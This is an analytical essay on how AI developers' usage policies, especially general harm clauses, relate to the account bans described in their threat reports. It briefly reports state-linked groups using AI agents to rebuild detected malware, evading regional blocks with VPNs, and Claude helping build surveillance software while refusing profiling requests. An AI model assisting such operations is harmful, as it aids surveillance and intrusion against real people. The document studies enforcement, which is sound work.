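# How AI developers use general harm clauses when they ban accounts for new kinds of misuse

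## Usage policies, threat reports and account bans

OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Microsoft (which sells AI services through its cloud and office software) all forbid certain uses of their AI models, look for customers who break the rules, and close their accounts. Since 2024 they have described some of this work in public threat reports, which cover misuse that a developer found on its service and the accounts it banned. The cases include propaganda under false names, dating scams, hacking and the surveillance of dissidents.

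Many rules in usage policies cover a particular kind of conduct, such as fraud. People find new ways to misuse a model faster than anyone can list them, so a developer may also rely on a general harm clause, a rule broad enough to cover harmful conduct the policy does not list. Such a clause lets a company act against a new kind of misuse as soon as it finds it, but also ban people for conduct that no specific rule warned them about. Knowing whether companies use the clause in these ways requires knowing which rule each ban rests on, and most of the public evidence on that comes from threat reports.

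### The rules a user accepts

Anyone who opens an account agrees to the developer's terms of service, a contract that covers matters like payment, minimum age and the company's right to suspend or end an account. The contract also includes a separate usage policy, which lists what customers may not use the service for, so a user who breaks the policy breaks the contract. Developers also publish lists of the countries where they offer their services. These limits apply whatever the user wants to do, so a student in an unsupported country who asks for help with algebra is also breaking a rule.

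One user can break several of these rules at once. In June 2026 OpenAI banned two groups of accounts, which it linked to China, that had produced comments and cartoons about American tariffs and data centers. OpenAI does not permit access from China, so the operators used virtual private networks, which disguise where a connection comes from, according to HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026). A Russian campaign that OpenAI stopped in August did the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*. In each case the operators broke one rule by connecting and another by using the model for covert propaganda, and either breach could have justified closing the accounts.

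A ban is a modest sanction. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, which describes its investigators' work, Anthropic says the aim is to "cut off access to Claude". The developer imposes no fine and brings no charges, though it may pass what it knows to the authorities. The ban also applies to an account, so the person behind it can try again. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described the return of an influence operation, probably Russian, whose operators were using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. The operators of the August 2026 campaign also used ChatGPT for only part of their work. It wrote the posts that advertised their fake think tank, so the ban took away their help with publicity. The articles on the think tank's website came from elsewhere, and 34 of the 36 that OpenAI sampled were copies of real academics' work.

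Sometimes the misused account belongs to a victim. Anthropic describes extortionists who stole a target company's access keys for AI services, then used one of them to run further attacks for about three weeks. SecurityBrief describes a related case from Google, in which an intruder got into a customer's cloud environment, switched on its AI services and ran unauthorized work there. Google said it had disrupted several of the campaigns it described by disabling accounts "and other assets". When a key is stolen, cutting off access also protects the paying customer.

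### From detection to publication

Anthropic divides the work of its threat intelligence team into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. A case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its report of that September, gives an idea of how much of this an outsider gets to see. It concerns a group of hackers whom Anthropic labels GTG-20006. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's internal designation for actors it has observed abusing AI.)

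Anthropic may first learn of misuse from its own software, its enforcement staff, an intelligence partner or public information. It did not say which of these led it to GTG-20006. A little more is publicly known about how OpenAI handled one kind of misuse in the autumn of 2026. *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* (Myers, 2026) described a team in San Francisco that examines ChatGPT prompts after software has flagged them as attempts to fabricate election material.

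Investigators next review the activity to work out what the user was doing and how. They can learn a great deal because they can read the user's instructions to the model. In the GTG-20006 case, they identified more than 20 target organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, defense bodies, embassies and think tanks. The hackers used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products caught their malware, AI agents rebuilt it. The human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions that drove these automated routines. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government agency.

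Developers hedge more about attribution, which means saying who is behind an account. Anthropic attempts it only "where the evidence allows". It called its findings "consistent with" public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, a name security researchers use for a Russian state hacking group, and it described one operator as a Russian speaker whose methods and targets fit Russian espionage. Developers do not seem to need attribution before they ban an account. OpenAI banned both of its Chinese clusters of June 2026, although it could not say who ran one of them. It traced the other to people who probably worked at a private technology firm with provincial government clients.

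Anthropic bans accounts at the disruption step of its process. It stated that it disrupted the activity in every case in the September report, which by its own description means that it banned the accounts. For GTG-20006, it gave neither the number of accounts nor the date it closed them. The date would be useful because a case can lead to a change in the rules. Under "strengthen", Anthropic lists its policies among the things it improves with the lessons of a case, along with its classifiers (programs that screen what users ask for and what the model produces) and its product safeguards. A reader who compares an old ban with today's usage policy may therefore find a prohibition that Anthropic wrote after the ban, perhaps because of that user.

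As a last step, Anthropic shares intelligence with governments and other companies where it sees reason to, and it publishes some of the cases. In its account of GTG-20006, Anthropic described the hackers' tools and victims over several pages but did not name the rule the group broke. The omission matters little in a case like this, because hardly anyone would doubt that stealing a ministry's mail is against the rules of an AI service. It matters more when the conduct is new or resembles something that ordinary customers do every day.

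### The reports since February 2024

OpenAI has published threat reports most often, starting in February 2024 with one on state-affiliated hackers. Microsoft, then its close partner, published a parallel account and a set of principles for dealing with such groups. In May 2024 OpenAI reported on influence operations, which it has since defined as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or political outcomes by people who hide their identity or intentions. The report covered five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. None scored above 2 on the Brookings Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. OpenAI published another report, *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), on October 9, in a year with many elections.

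In 2025 the reports became broader collections. OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) on February 21 and used the same title for a June 5 report, which contains ten cases of social engineering (tricking people into giving something up), covert influence and hacking. In the October 7 report, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) counted more than 40 networks since February 2024. OpenAI published another collection, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), on February 25, 2026.

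After that, each OpenAI report covered only one or two operations, all of them influence operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 10, 2026) covered the two Chinese clusters, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 25, 2026) covered the fake think tank. Tom's Hardware called the August report OpenAI's sixth, but a count of the company's own pages gives nine by then. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026) covered a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed articles with real news outlets under invented bylines. The Russian campaign was the first OpenAI had disrupted that rated a 5 on the Breakout Scale.

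Anthropic has published less often and at greater length, with reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. The September 2026 report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and sorts its cases into seven "harm areas": hacking, fraud, surveillance, influence operations, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

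The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) does this work at Google. It published an analysis of AI misuse in January 2025 and updated it on November 5 with Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), in which the main news was malware that uses AI while it runs. The tracker has since come out about once a quarter. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of February 12 has distillation in its title, and the Google tracker of May 11 described attackers using generative models on an industrial scale. The Google tracker of September 8 is subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy", and the Google tracker of November 16 covers attackers who run several AI agents together. The series includes misuse of other companies' tools, so some of the incidents probably involved no Google account that Google could ban.

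Microsoft is harder to place in this sequence. Anthropic cites a July 2026 Microsoft report on a technique that GTG-20006 also used, but says the report is about the method of theft and malware delivery, which is a separate subject from closing accounts.

### What the published cases leave out

The companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic wrote that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel it had identified. It is hard to estimate how much enforcement the reports leave out, but one figure from OpenAI gives a sense of it. In November 2026 the company said that every week it takes action against between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts involved in campaigns to copy its models, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). OpenAI had reported 40-odd networks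 in its first twenty months of public reporting. The two numbers measure different things, since a network may contain many accounts and "action" may stop short of a ban, but the published cases are clearly not a fair sample of enforcement.

This selection partly helps a study of general harm clauses. If a developer ever needs a catch-all rule, it will most likely be for something novel, and Anthropic says it publishes novel cases. But the reports cannot show how often bans rest on general harm clauses. Even if ten published bans each had a clear basis in a specific rule, they would be very weak evidence about the thousands of unpublished ones. A company might also prefer not to publish a ban that had little basis in its rules, though the reports offer no evidence either way.

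The companies are also describing their own conduct, and outsiders can check only some of what they say. Anyone could compare the fake think tank's articles with the originals, and in at least one case a social media platform's transparency settings placed an invented American or Western journalist in Iran. But only the developer has the prompts, the account records and basic facts about the bans. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it closed in the two operations of October 2026. Most news coverage retells the company's report, so it adds less than its volume suggests.

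Even with their inside view, developers have an incomplete picture of misuse. Some of the best evidence in these reports comes from operators who used ChatGPT to report on their work to their superiors, as the Chinese accounts did in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). Operators tend to overstate their success in such documents. The Russian operators in Latin America asked the model to find incidents they could falsely take credit for, and OpenAI could not confirm all their claims.

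The notice a developer sends to a banned user may differ from what it tells the public, and these notices rarely come to light. State hackers, for example, have little reason to publish theirs. The public record therefore shows the cited ground, meaning the reason the developer chose to state openly, which may not be the actual reason for the ban.

Developers often give only a brief reason for a ban, without identifying the policy that the account violated. Anthropic sorts cases by subject into seven harm areas, but a heading such as "surveillance" does not identify a clause in a contract. Nimmo and colleagues wrote that the 40-odd networks OpenAI reported "violated our usage policies", and that OpenAI bans accounts when activity "violates our policies". That wording could describe a ban for fraud or a ban under a general clause against harm, and a casual reader might think it includes a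 ban for logging in from the wrong country.

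## What a general harm clause is, and what the four policies say

A general harm clause, also called a catch-all or residual clause, prohibits users from causing harm, whatever the method. OpenAI had a simple one in 2024, which the website of another company, WiredWhite, reproduced as "Don't use our service to harm yourself or others".

Usage policies contain other broad wording that is easy to mistake for a general harm clause. To tell them apart, suppose a licensed betting company legally uses a chatbot to write friendly, truthful messages that draw recovering gambling addicts back to its site. A general harm clause would forbid the messages because they harm the people who receive them.

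### Wording that resembles a general harm clause

Most of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* consists of named prohibitions with open-ended examples. A heading bans a kind of conduct, and a list of examples follows, introduced by "This includes". The examples under the critical infrastructure heading include power grids, water treatment facilities and medical devices. The rule would also cover sabotaging a dam, even though the list doesn't mention dams. But the list is open only within its subject, so the infrastructure rule could not cover the betting company. The phrase "including but not limited to", common in contracts, works the same way.

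An illegality clause bans anything illegal, so it covers a wide range of conduct without listing it. Anthropic forbids users to "violate any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction". This clause applies based on whether conduct is lawful, not whether it hurts anyone, so it covers a charity that runs a raffle without the right permit but not the betting company. The words "in your jurisdiction" also make the clause harder to apply to state-backed misuse, since a government may have authorized what its employees do with the model. Read literally, the clause would not cover an official who monitors dissidents as domestic law allows, though Anthropic has a separate rule on surveillance.

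Some policies give the company a right to suspend accounts at its own discretion. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lets the company "withhold access where we reasonably believe it necessary" to protect its service, its users or anyone else. OpenAI could close the betting company's account on that basis. For the customer, the result would be much the same as a ban under a general harm clause. But a harm clause limits what customers may do, so a ban under it means that the customer broke a rule, whereas OpenAI can use its discretion clause even if the customer broke none. This could also affect an appeal, which OpenAI invites from users who think it made a mistake in enforcing its policy. Someone accused of breaking a rule can answer that they did not break it, while someone cut off under the discretion clause has to argue that OpenAI's belief was unreasonable, probably without seeing the evidence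 for it.

Finally, a policy may state its purpose in terms of harm. Anthropic introduces its rules as a way to stop people from using its products to "create or contribute to real-world harm". This wording is as broad as any harm clause, but it explains why the rules exist and doesn't forbid anything itself. It might help someone interpret an unclear rule. OpenAI's statement that it holds people accountable for "inappropriate use" is similar, because OpenAI does not define inappropriate use apart from its rules.

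### OpenAI's move from a general rule to a list

OpenAI's current policy ends with a changelog that goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that it did not allow tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts. At that time it had guidelines for particular applications. It later had a formal app review, and until October 2022 developers had to wait for approval after they submitted an application. A company that approves each application in advance needs a catch-all rule less, since it can reject any that worry it. In November 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would look for violations with both automated and manual methods. Three months later it merged its separate rules on use cases and content into a single set of usage policies. From then on it had to deal with more misuse after the fact and needed rules that would cover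 whatever it found.

OpenAI's rule against harming "yourself or others" seems to date from January 10, 2024. OpenAI's changelog lists a revision that day but describes it only as clearer and more specific to each service. Lunar AI (2024), a company that adapted OpenAI's policy for its own service, gave its version the same date. That version lets users do as they see fit if they obey the law and "don't harm yourself or others". WiredWhite's copy of the rule is undated but agrees with Lunar AI's. Both are weaker evidence than OpenAI's own page would be.

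In WiredWhite's copy, the rule goes on to give examples, including promoting suicide or self-harm, developing or using weapons, injuring others and destroying property. It is still a general harm clause rather than a named prohibition, because the examples illustrate harm itself. OpenAI also had a separate rule requiring users to comply with applicable laws. If OpenAI had meant to forbid only illegal harm, the harm rule would have added very little, so it is most naturally read as covering some lawful conduct too.

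In its version, Lunar AI also admits that it "cannot predict all beneficial or abusive uses of our technology", and so watches for new kinds of abuse. Lunar AI seems to have taken most of the surrounding text from OpenAI. If it took this sentence too, then OpenAI came close to explaining why it wanted a general rule.

The next entry in the changelog, from January 2025, concerns prohibitions under applicable laws, which suggests that OpenAI did not change the harm rule then. The large change came with the version of October 29, 2025, which OpenAI described as a universal set of policies across its products. In a copy of that version of OpenAI's *Usage policies*, the relevant section is titled "Protect people". It opens with a statement that everyone has a right to safety and security. The words "So you cannot use our services for" then introduce a list that starts with threats, intimidation,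 harassment and defamation.

The list has twelve items in the version of November 20, 2026. The items on self-harm, weapons, violence and the destruction of other people's property correspond to the examples in the 2024 rule. Others, such as real money gambling and unsolicited safety testing, are much more specific. OpenAI therefore kept the examples, added to them and dropped the general rule they had illustrated. It also introduced the list without "for example" or "including", so the section does not forbid harmful conduct that fits none of the items.

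I find it hard to read "Protect people" as an instruction that a user disobeys by hurting people, because that reading doesn't seem to fit the other section titles.

The titles in OpenAI's policy name the company's aims, and the lists beneath them contain the rules. One title, for example, is "Empower people", and OpenAI presumably does not ban customers for failing to do that.

The date of the rewrite affects which bans in OpenAI's threat reports could have been based on the general rule. Another copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies*, saved on October 3, 2025, already has wording from the new list, so OpenAI seems to have posted the text almost four weeks before it took effect on October 29. Its report on 40-odd networks came out on October 7. The general rule was therefore probably still in force when OpenAI closed those networks' accounts, and the company could have cited it. It could no longer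 cite the rule for accounts it closed after October 29.

### What general wording OpenAI kept

The broadest wording in the current policy is the discretion clause, which was already in the October 2025 version. Lunar AI's 2024 text instead ties suspension and termination to "violating our policies". OpenAI may therefore have moved its general language from the rules for users to the description of its own powers. This conclusion is tentative because it relies on Lunar AI's adaptation and because OpenAI's terms of service may have given it a similar power all along.

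OpenAI also forbids "illicit activities, goods, or services". This is best read as an illegality clause, although "illicit" is slightly looser than "illegal" and can describe something merely improper. A company could therefore try to stretch the clause to cover lawful conduct that most people condemn.

The "Empower people" section is broader. It bans using the service to manipulate or deceive people, to interfere with their human rights or to exploit their vulnerabilities, "including any use for" a list of purposes such as fraud, impersonation and election interference. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, found no material change in this passage between late June and late July 2026, and the November version keeps the same opening. These prohibitions are wide, but they are still named prohibitions, since each describes something the user does to other people.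 The ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities would easily cover the messages to recovering gamblers, and the item on real money gambling may also cover them. A harm that seems to need a catch-all rule may therefore have a named rule in one company's policy and none in another's.

The November 2026 version still has one general harm clause, which says that OpenAI's tools "must not be used to endanger anyone under 18". The clause is general because it prohibits a result, which a user could bring about in ways that the specific prohibitions after it, such as those on dangerous challenges and unhealthy dieting, do not cover. It has the same form as the 2024 rule but protects fewer people.

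OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026), a help page about the November version, lists the changes as clarifications on model training, young people and high-stakes uses. It also lists approval requirements for national security and law enforcement work and for services that resell access to OpenAI's models. None of these changes restores a general rule against harming adults.

### Anthropic's headings and its ban on illegality

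Neither Anthropic's 2024 policy nor its 2026 policy appears to have a general harm clause. Before June 2024, the company kept separate lists of prohibited uses and prohibited business cases. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) explains that it merged them into "Universal Usage Standards", which apply to both businesses and individuals. The resulting *Usage Policy* (2024) took effect on June 6, 2024.

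The widest clause in the 2024 text told users not to "engage in or facilitate any illegal activity". Anthropic listed it second of two items under a heading about illegal or highly regulated weapons and goods, and followed it with examples about drugs, human trafficking and prostitution. A user could reasonably have taken it for a rule about illicit trade. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* announced a further revision in 2025, and the current version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), took effect on November 12, 2026. Illegal activity now has its own heading, the first in the document, and the reference to "any other applicable laws" makes clear that the rule is broad.

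The word "harm" also became more prominent between 2024 and 2026, but in a sentence that creates no duty. The earlier policy's stated purpose was to help users stay safe and ensure that people used the products responsibly. The newer policy refers to preventing "real-world harm".

Anthropic also needs less evidence than before to act. In 2024 it could suspend or terminate access "if we learn that you have violated" the policy. Now it can do so if it suspects that a user may have violated it. This gives the company considerably more freedom and could make weak cases easier to act on. But it must still suspect a breach of some rule. OpenAI's discretion clause has no such requirement, so the two clauses belong in different categories.

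Some of Anthropic's broadest language appears in items that look narrow. Under the heading on fraud and abuse, users may not "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". This resembles an illegality clause, but with other companies' rules in place of the law. Someone who uses Claude to run fake accounts on a social network will often break that network's terms, and therefore Anthropic's policy. Another item, on bypassing Claude's safeguards, includes the phrase "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". In context, the phrase describes one way of getting around a safeguard, though on its own it could cover almost any objectionable request. A user who asks an unwelcome question without trying to bypass a safeguard would therefore have a fair defense.

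Anthropic has responded to new misuse mainly by writing more specific rules. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (October 8, 2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. Anthropic wrote that it had drawn on new patterns of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. A new section on deceptive campaigns covers fake personas, hidden sponsorship and networks of supposedly independent websites. Anthropic says the policy already prohibited this activity through rules spread across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation.

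The 2024 text mostly supports this. It banned fake personas that mislead people about where content comes from, along with fake reviews, comments and media. Two items in the new section have no obvious counterpart in the 2024 text: planting misleading material in the sources that AI systems use for their answers, and selling deceptive campaigns as a service. An investigator could probably have applied the older rules on false personas and misleading content to both, but a customer would have found it harder to see that those rules applied.

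Anthropic also tells users that it will update the policy as it learns about "unanticipated risks", so a new kind of misuse may appear before the policy has a rule that describes it.

### Google's "harmful activities"

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 17, 2024, and that version was still online in August 2026. It is far shorter than Anthropic's, with four numbered rules and a list of examples under each. The third rule is "Do not engage in sexually explicit, violent, hateful, or harmful activities". It is hard to say whether this is a general harm clause.

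The wording suggests that it is. Google addresses the rule to users, forbids something and gives harm as the reason. The examples follow the words "This includes", so the list need not be complete. On a literal reading, the betting company breaks the rule. The word "harmful" would then matter, because nothing else in the policy obviously applies. The messages are legal and truthful, they contain no malware, and Google has no item on gambling.

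The context suggests a narrower reading. "Harmful" comes at the end of a series of more specific words, and the examples beneath it are hatred, harassment, violence and sexually explicit content, which are all kinds of offensive or aggressive material. Harassment and bullying fit least well under "sexually explicit", "violent" or "hateful", so Google may have added "harmful" just to cover them. The other three rules deal with danger and illegality, security, and deception. If "harmful activities" meant every activity that does harm, it would cover much of what those rules cover, and Google would have had little need to write them.

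Meta's use of a similar phrase supports the narrow reading a little. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a study of how developers write and use such policies, quotes Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 model, which includes "hateful and harmful activities" among the risks Meta wanted to reduce in training. Meta used the phrase as a label for a group of topics, including defamation, self-harm and eating disorders. Google may have used "harmful" in the same way. The study also reports that developers consider their usage policies when they filter training data and train models to refuse requests. Lists of topics suit that work better than a general rule against harm, which would leave engineers to decide what to filter.

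The previous version, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023), dated March 14, opened with a ban on "dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities". Google wrote in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the replacement did not introduce new policies or change enforcement. If so, the phrase "harmful activities" cannot have given Google a power it lacked before, though Google may already have interpreted the older wording broadly.

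On balance, the clause meets the definition, because it forbids harm broadly enough to cover conduct that Google does not list. But it is a weak example, and a user would have good arguments for reading it narrowly. If Google published a ban that cited the clause for conduct unlike the listed examples, that would show that Google reads it broadly. The word "dangerous" in Google's first rule raises the same problem, with examples that range from terrorism to automated decisions about insurance.

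Google also considers harm when making exceptions to its rules. It may allow exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". OpenAI can grant exceptions to approved partners, and Anthropic can adjust its restrictions for some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. A developer may therefore weigh harm when deciding whether to excuse conduct that a specific rule forbids, even if it has no general harm clause.

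### Microsoft's two documents

Microsoft has an Acceptable Use Policy for its online services in general and a code of conduct for its AI services. The Acceptable Use Policy has long banned illegal use and use that could harm the service or interfere with other customers. The rule against harming the service protects computer systems, so it would not apply to the gambling messages, which don't harm Microsoft's servers.

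Microsoft's code of conduct is closer to a true general harm clause. The 2023 version applied to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to businesses. It prohibited, in substance, any content that could harm individuals or society. That is broader in one respect than OpenAI's 2024 rule, because the content only had to be capable of harm. Microsoft has since revised and renamed the code, so the 2023 wording is a poor guide to the rules behind a ban in 2026.

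The table gives the widest clause in each version. OpenAI's 2026 policy has two entries because its widest clause is not a rule for users and its one general harm clause applies only to minors.

| Company | Version | Widest clause | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as copied by WiredWhite | January 10, 2024 (probable date) | "Don't use our service to harm yourself or others" | General harm clause with examples |
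| OpenAI | November 20, 2026 | "withhold access where we reasonably believe it necessary" | Discretion clause |
| OpenAI | November 20, 2026 | "must not be used to endanger anyone under 18" | General harm clause, for minors only |
| Anthropic | June 6, 2024 | "Engage in or facilitate any illegal activity" | Illegality clause |
| Anthropic | November 12, 2026 | "Violate any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction" | Illegality clause |
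| Google | December 17, 2024 | "Do not engage in sexually explicit, violent, hateful, or harmful activities" | General harm clause if read literally |
| Microsoft | 2023 code of conduct | Content that could inflict harm on individuals or society (paraphrase) | General harm clause |

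## How to tell whether a clause decided a ban

Someone who used ChatGPT to run a romance scam in 2024 broke OpenAI's general rule against harming others. They also broke the law, and a separate OpenAI rule required users to obey it. OpenAI could have closed the account under that second rule alone, so it did not need the general one.

A clause is decisive if no other rule in force would have supported the ban without it.

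### The strike-out test

A general harm clause decided a ban if it was the only rule in force on the day of the ban that the user's conduct broke. Checking this means comparing the conduct with every other rule in force that day. If the conduct broke any of them, the general clause was not decisive.

A general harm clause decided a ban exactly when it was the only rule that the conduct broke. Some policies may have more than one such clause, and these have to be considered together. Otherwise, if the conduct broke two overlapping clauses, each would make the other look unnecessary. Together, the clauses decided the ban if the conduct broke at least one of them and no other rule.

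The same test works for any other rule. If a user broke only the rule against fraud, that rule was decisive. If the user broke two rules and the developer could have closed the account under either, neither was decisive.

The result depends on what goes into B. B excludes OpenAI's discretion clause because users cannot break it. If that clause counted as a rule, it would remain after every strike-out, and no clause in OpenAI's policy could be decisive. B includes illegality clauses. All four developers forbid illegal use in some form, so a general harm clause can normally decide a ban only when the harmful conduct was lawful or when nobody could be sure it was illegal.

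The rules must also come from the right version of the policy. Anthropic's current text took effect after every ban in its September report.

B should include only breaches over which a developer would plausibly close an account. Anthropic, for example, forbids users to submit AI-assisted work without proper attribution, but it can respond to a breach with a warning or a limit on use. Suppose a user does something terrible that no rule describes and also hands in an unattributed essay that Claude wrote. If B included the essay, we would conclude that a general clause was not decisive, though nobody would believe that the essay got the user banned. Outsiders have to judge for themselves which breaches are serious enough to include.

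### Cited, sufficient and motivating grounds

The cited ground is the reason the developer gives publicly for a ban, and it may not be the only ground. A sufficient ground is any rule that would have supported the ban by itself, whether or not the developer mentioned it. The motivating ground is the one that led the investigators to close the account.

The cited ground, the motivating ground and the sufficient grounds for a ban can all differ. Suppose an investigator finds a user in an unsupported country who is compiling files on journalists, and she closes the account because of the files. Her employer announces that it banned the user for connecting from an unsupported country, perhaps because that is easier to prove. The cited ground is the access rule and the motivating ground is the surveillance rule, but either rule was sufficient on its own.

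Threat reports give the cited ground, if they give any. A reader can work out the sufficient grounds by comparing the policy with the conduct in the report. Companies usually don't publish the motivating ground, though a report may contain a clue. For example, Anthropic found a political campaign in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI led it to look for coordinated inauthentic behavior (linked fake accounts that pose as independent people). The tip explains why Anthropic began investigating, but Anthropic could have banned the account for something else it found.

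The strike-out test can show only whether a company's other rules were enough to justify the ban without the general clause. Even if they were, the investigator may have had only the general clause in mind.

### Four grades of citation

Developers differ in how much they disclose about the cited ground, and four grades capture most of the variation.

| Grade | What the developer states | Example |
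|---|---|---|
| A | The rule that the user broke | The Iranian accounts in the next part of this section, for which Anthropic named three rules |
| B | The forbidden conduct, given as the reason for the ban | 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for "malicious cyber activity" |
| C | Only that the user violated "our policies" | The 40-odd networks that OpenAI had reported by October 2025 |
| D | No ground | The hacking group GTG-20006, which Anthropic linked to Russia |

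Nearly every threat report describes what the user did, so a description gets a B only if the developer presents that conduct as its reason for the ban. Anthropic gave no such reason for banning GTG-20006, so that case gets a D.

A developer can describe the same ban more specifically on one page than on another, and the more specific statement should set the grade. The phrase "malicious cyber activity" comes from Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), which introduces a study of accounts the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. In the study, Anthropic wrote that it banned them for violating "cyber-related parts of our Usage Policy". This narrows the possibilities to a few rules but doesn't identify a specific one, so a B still seems right.

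A statement about a whole group of cases is also hard to grade. Anthropic gave no grounds for the ban in its account of GTG-14010, an operation that tracked and tried to recruit Uyghurs in Syria. At the start of its chapter on surveillance, however, it named two prohibitions, one on non-consensual surveillance and profiling and one on violating people's civil liberties and human rights, and said that the actors in every case had violated the Usage Policy. Because it did not match rules to cases, GTG-14010 gets a B.

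The grades measure disclosure, so a low grade does not mean that a ban was unjustified. An A also does not require a named prohibition. OpenAI would have earned one if it had closed an account in 2024 and cited its general rule against harming others.

### A worked case: 16 accounts and three cited rules

In a case it labeled GTG-34007, Anthropic banned 16 accounts that belonged to two linked units. It assessed with high confidence that both units were associated with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies. One unit claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to analyze 155,216 tweets and produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude to write surveillance software. Its main product was a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-time tool, that collected the identities of social media users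 in bulk. Both units built software for a central system whose files on people included their beliefs and criminal records.

Anthropic cited its prohibitions on non-consensual surveillance and profiling and on misinformation, along with its Supported Regions Policy, which governs where customers may use Claude.

Without the surveillance rule, the region rule would still have been enough for a ban. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require customers to comply with both the Usage Policy and the Supported Regions Policy, so a customer can break one while obeying the other. A unit in Qom would break the region rule just by using Claude. An operator abroad would probably have broken it too, because Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the restriction to organizations controlled by unsupported jurisdictions, "regardless of where they operate". Iran is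 listed in The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

Without the region rule, the ban has to rest on what the units did with Claude. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quoted the surveillance rule as it stood before the 2026 rewrite. The rule forbade users to "target or track a person's physical location, emotional state, or communication without their consent". Picking out 39 accounts to monitor fits that wording well, and when Anthropic revised the policy in 2025, it listed profiling among the uses it restricted.

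The software fits the rule less clearly, because writing a program that tracks people is different from tracking them. But a member of the Qom unit also used the extension to harvest identities, so the unit did both. Anthropic was already interpreting the rule broadly at the time. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026), its March help page about AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, groups "unauthorized data collection" with surveillance. Between January and July of that year, Anthropic closed the accounts described in its surveillance chapter.

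**Without the misinformation rule**, the other two rules remain and the ban loses little support. The clearest evidence of misinformation concerns someone who cloned the voices of three Iranian writers and prepared propaganda about the Supreme Leader's succession. Anthropic described this person as a separate actor at the same location as one of the units, and did not make clear whether the 16 accounts included theirs. The rule may not have applied to an account used only for programming.

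So none of the three cited rules was decisive for the group as a whole, though one could have been decisive for a single account. If one of the 16 users did only harmless office work, that user broke only the region rule, which would make it decisive for that account. Anthropic did not publish a breakdown by user that would show whether this happened.

The units probably broke other rules that Anthropic did not cite. The Qom unit built a phishing page that asked for national identity numbers, and the current policy forbids phishing by name. It also built a tool that matched phone numbers to identities. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Privacy and Identity Rights Violations* reproduces a rule against collecting "non-public contact details" without permission, which seems to cover that tool. A developer need not list every rule a user broke, so the cited grounds may be only part of B.

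Anthropic's policy has no general harm clause, so no such clause could have decided this ban. The closest rule is the prohibition on violating civil liberties and human rights, which Anthropic mentioned at the start of the surveillance chapter. Without that prohibition, the other rules would still justify the ban. It may also cover less than it appears to, because the item with that wording in Anthropic's current policy applies only to law enforcement applications.

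The reason for the bans is unknown. Anthropic reported that Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with much of the surveillance software. The refusals, or a sign that the users were in Iran, might have drawn attention to the accounts.

### A harm that no rule describes

A hypothetical case shows how a general clause could decide a ban. A man in a dispute with his town council uses a chatbot to write 400 public records requests every week. Each request is polite, truthful and different from the others. He signs them with his own name and mentions that he used AI, and the law sets no limit on how many he may send. The three people who answer the requests also process housing benefits, so families soon wait months for their money. The man keeps sending requests even though he knows about the delays.

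He does not deceive or monitor anyone, attack any computer or break any law, and on an ordinary reading no named prohibition covers what he does. Under OpenAI's 2024 policy, B would contain only the rule against harming others, so that general clause would decide the ban, assuming that delayed benefits count as harm. Under Anthropic's current policy, B would be empty, so the company would have no rule to cite. OpenAI could now cut him off under its discretion clause.

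An investigator at Anthropic who wanted to stop the man from sending the records office 400 unwelcome letters a week might go through the policy again, looking for a rule that applies. Anthropic forbids the "generation or distribution of spam", and the letters are a little like spam. It also forbids disrupting "electoral or civic processes", which might include the office's work. And it forbids denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a computer system with traffic in much the same way that the man overwhelms the office with letters.

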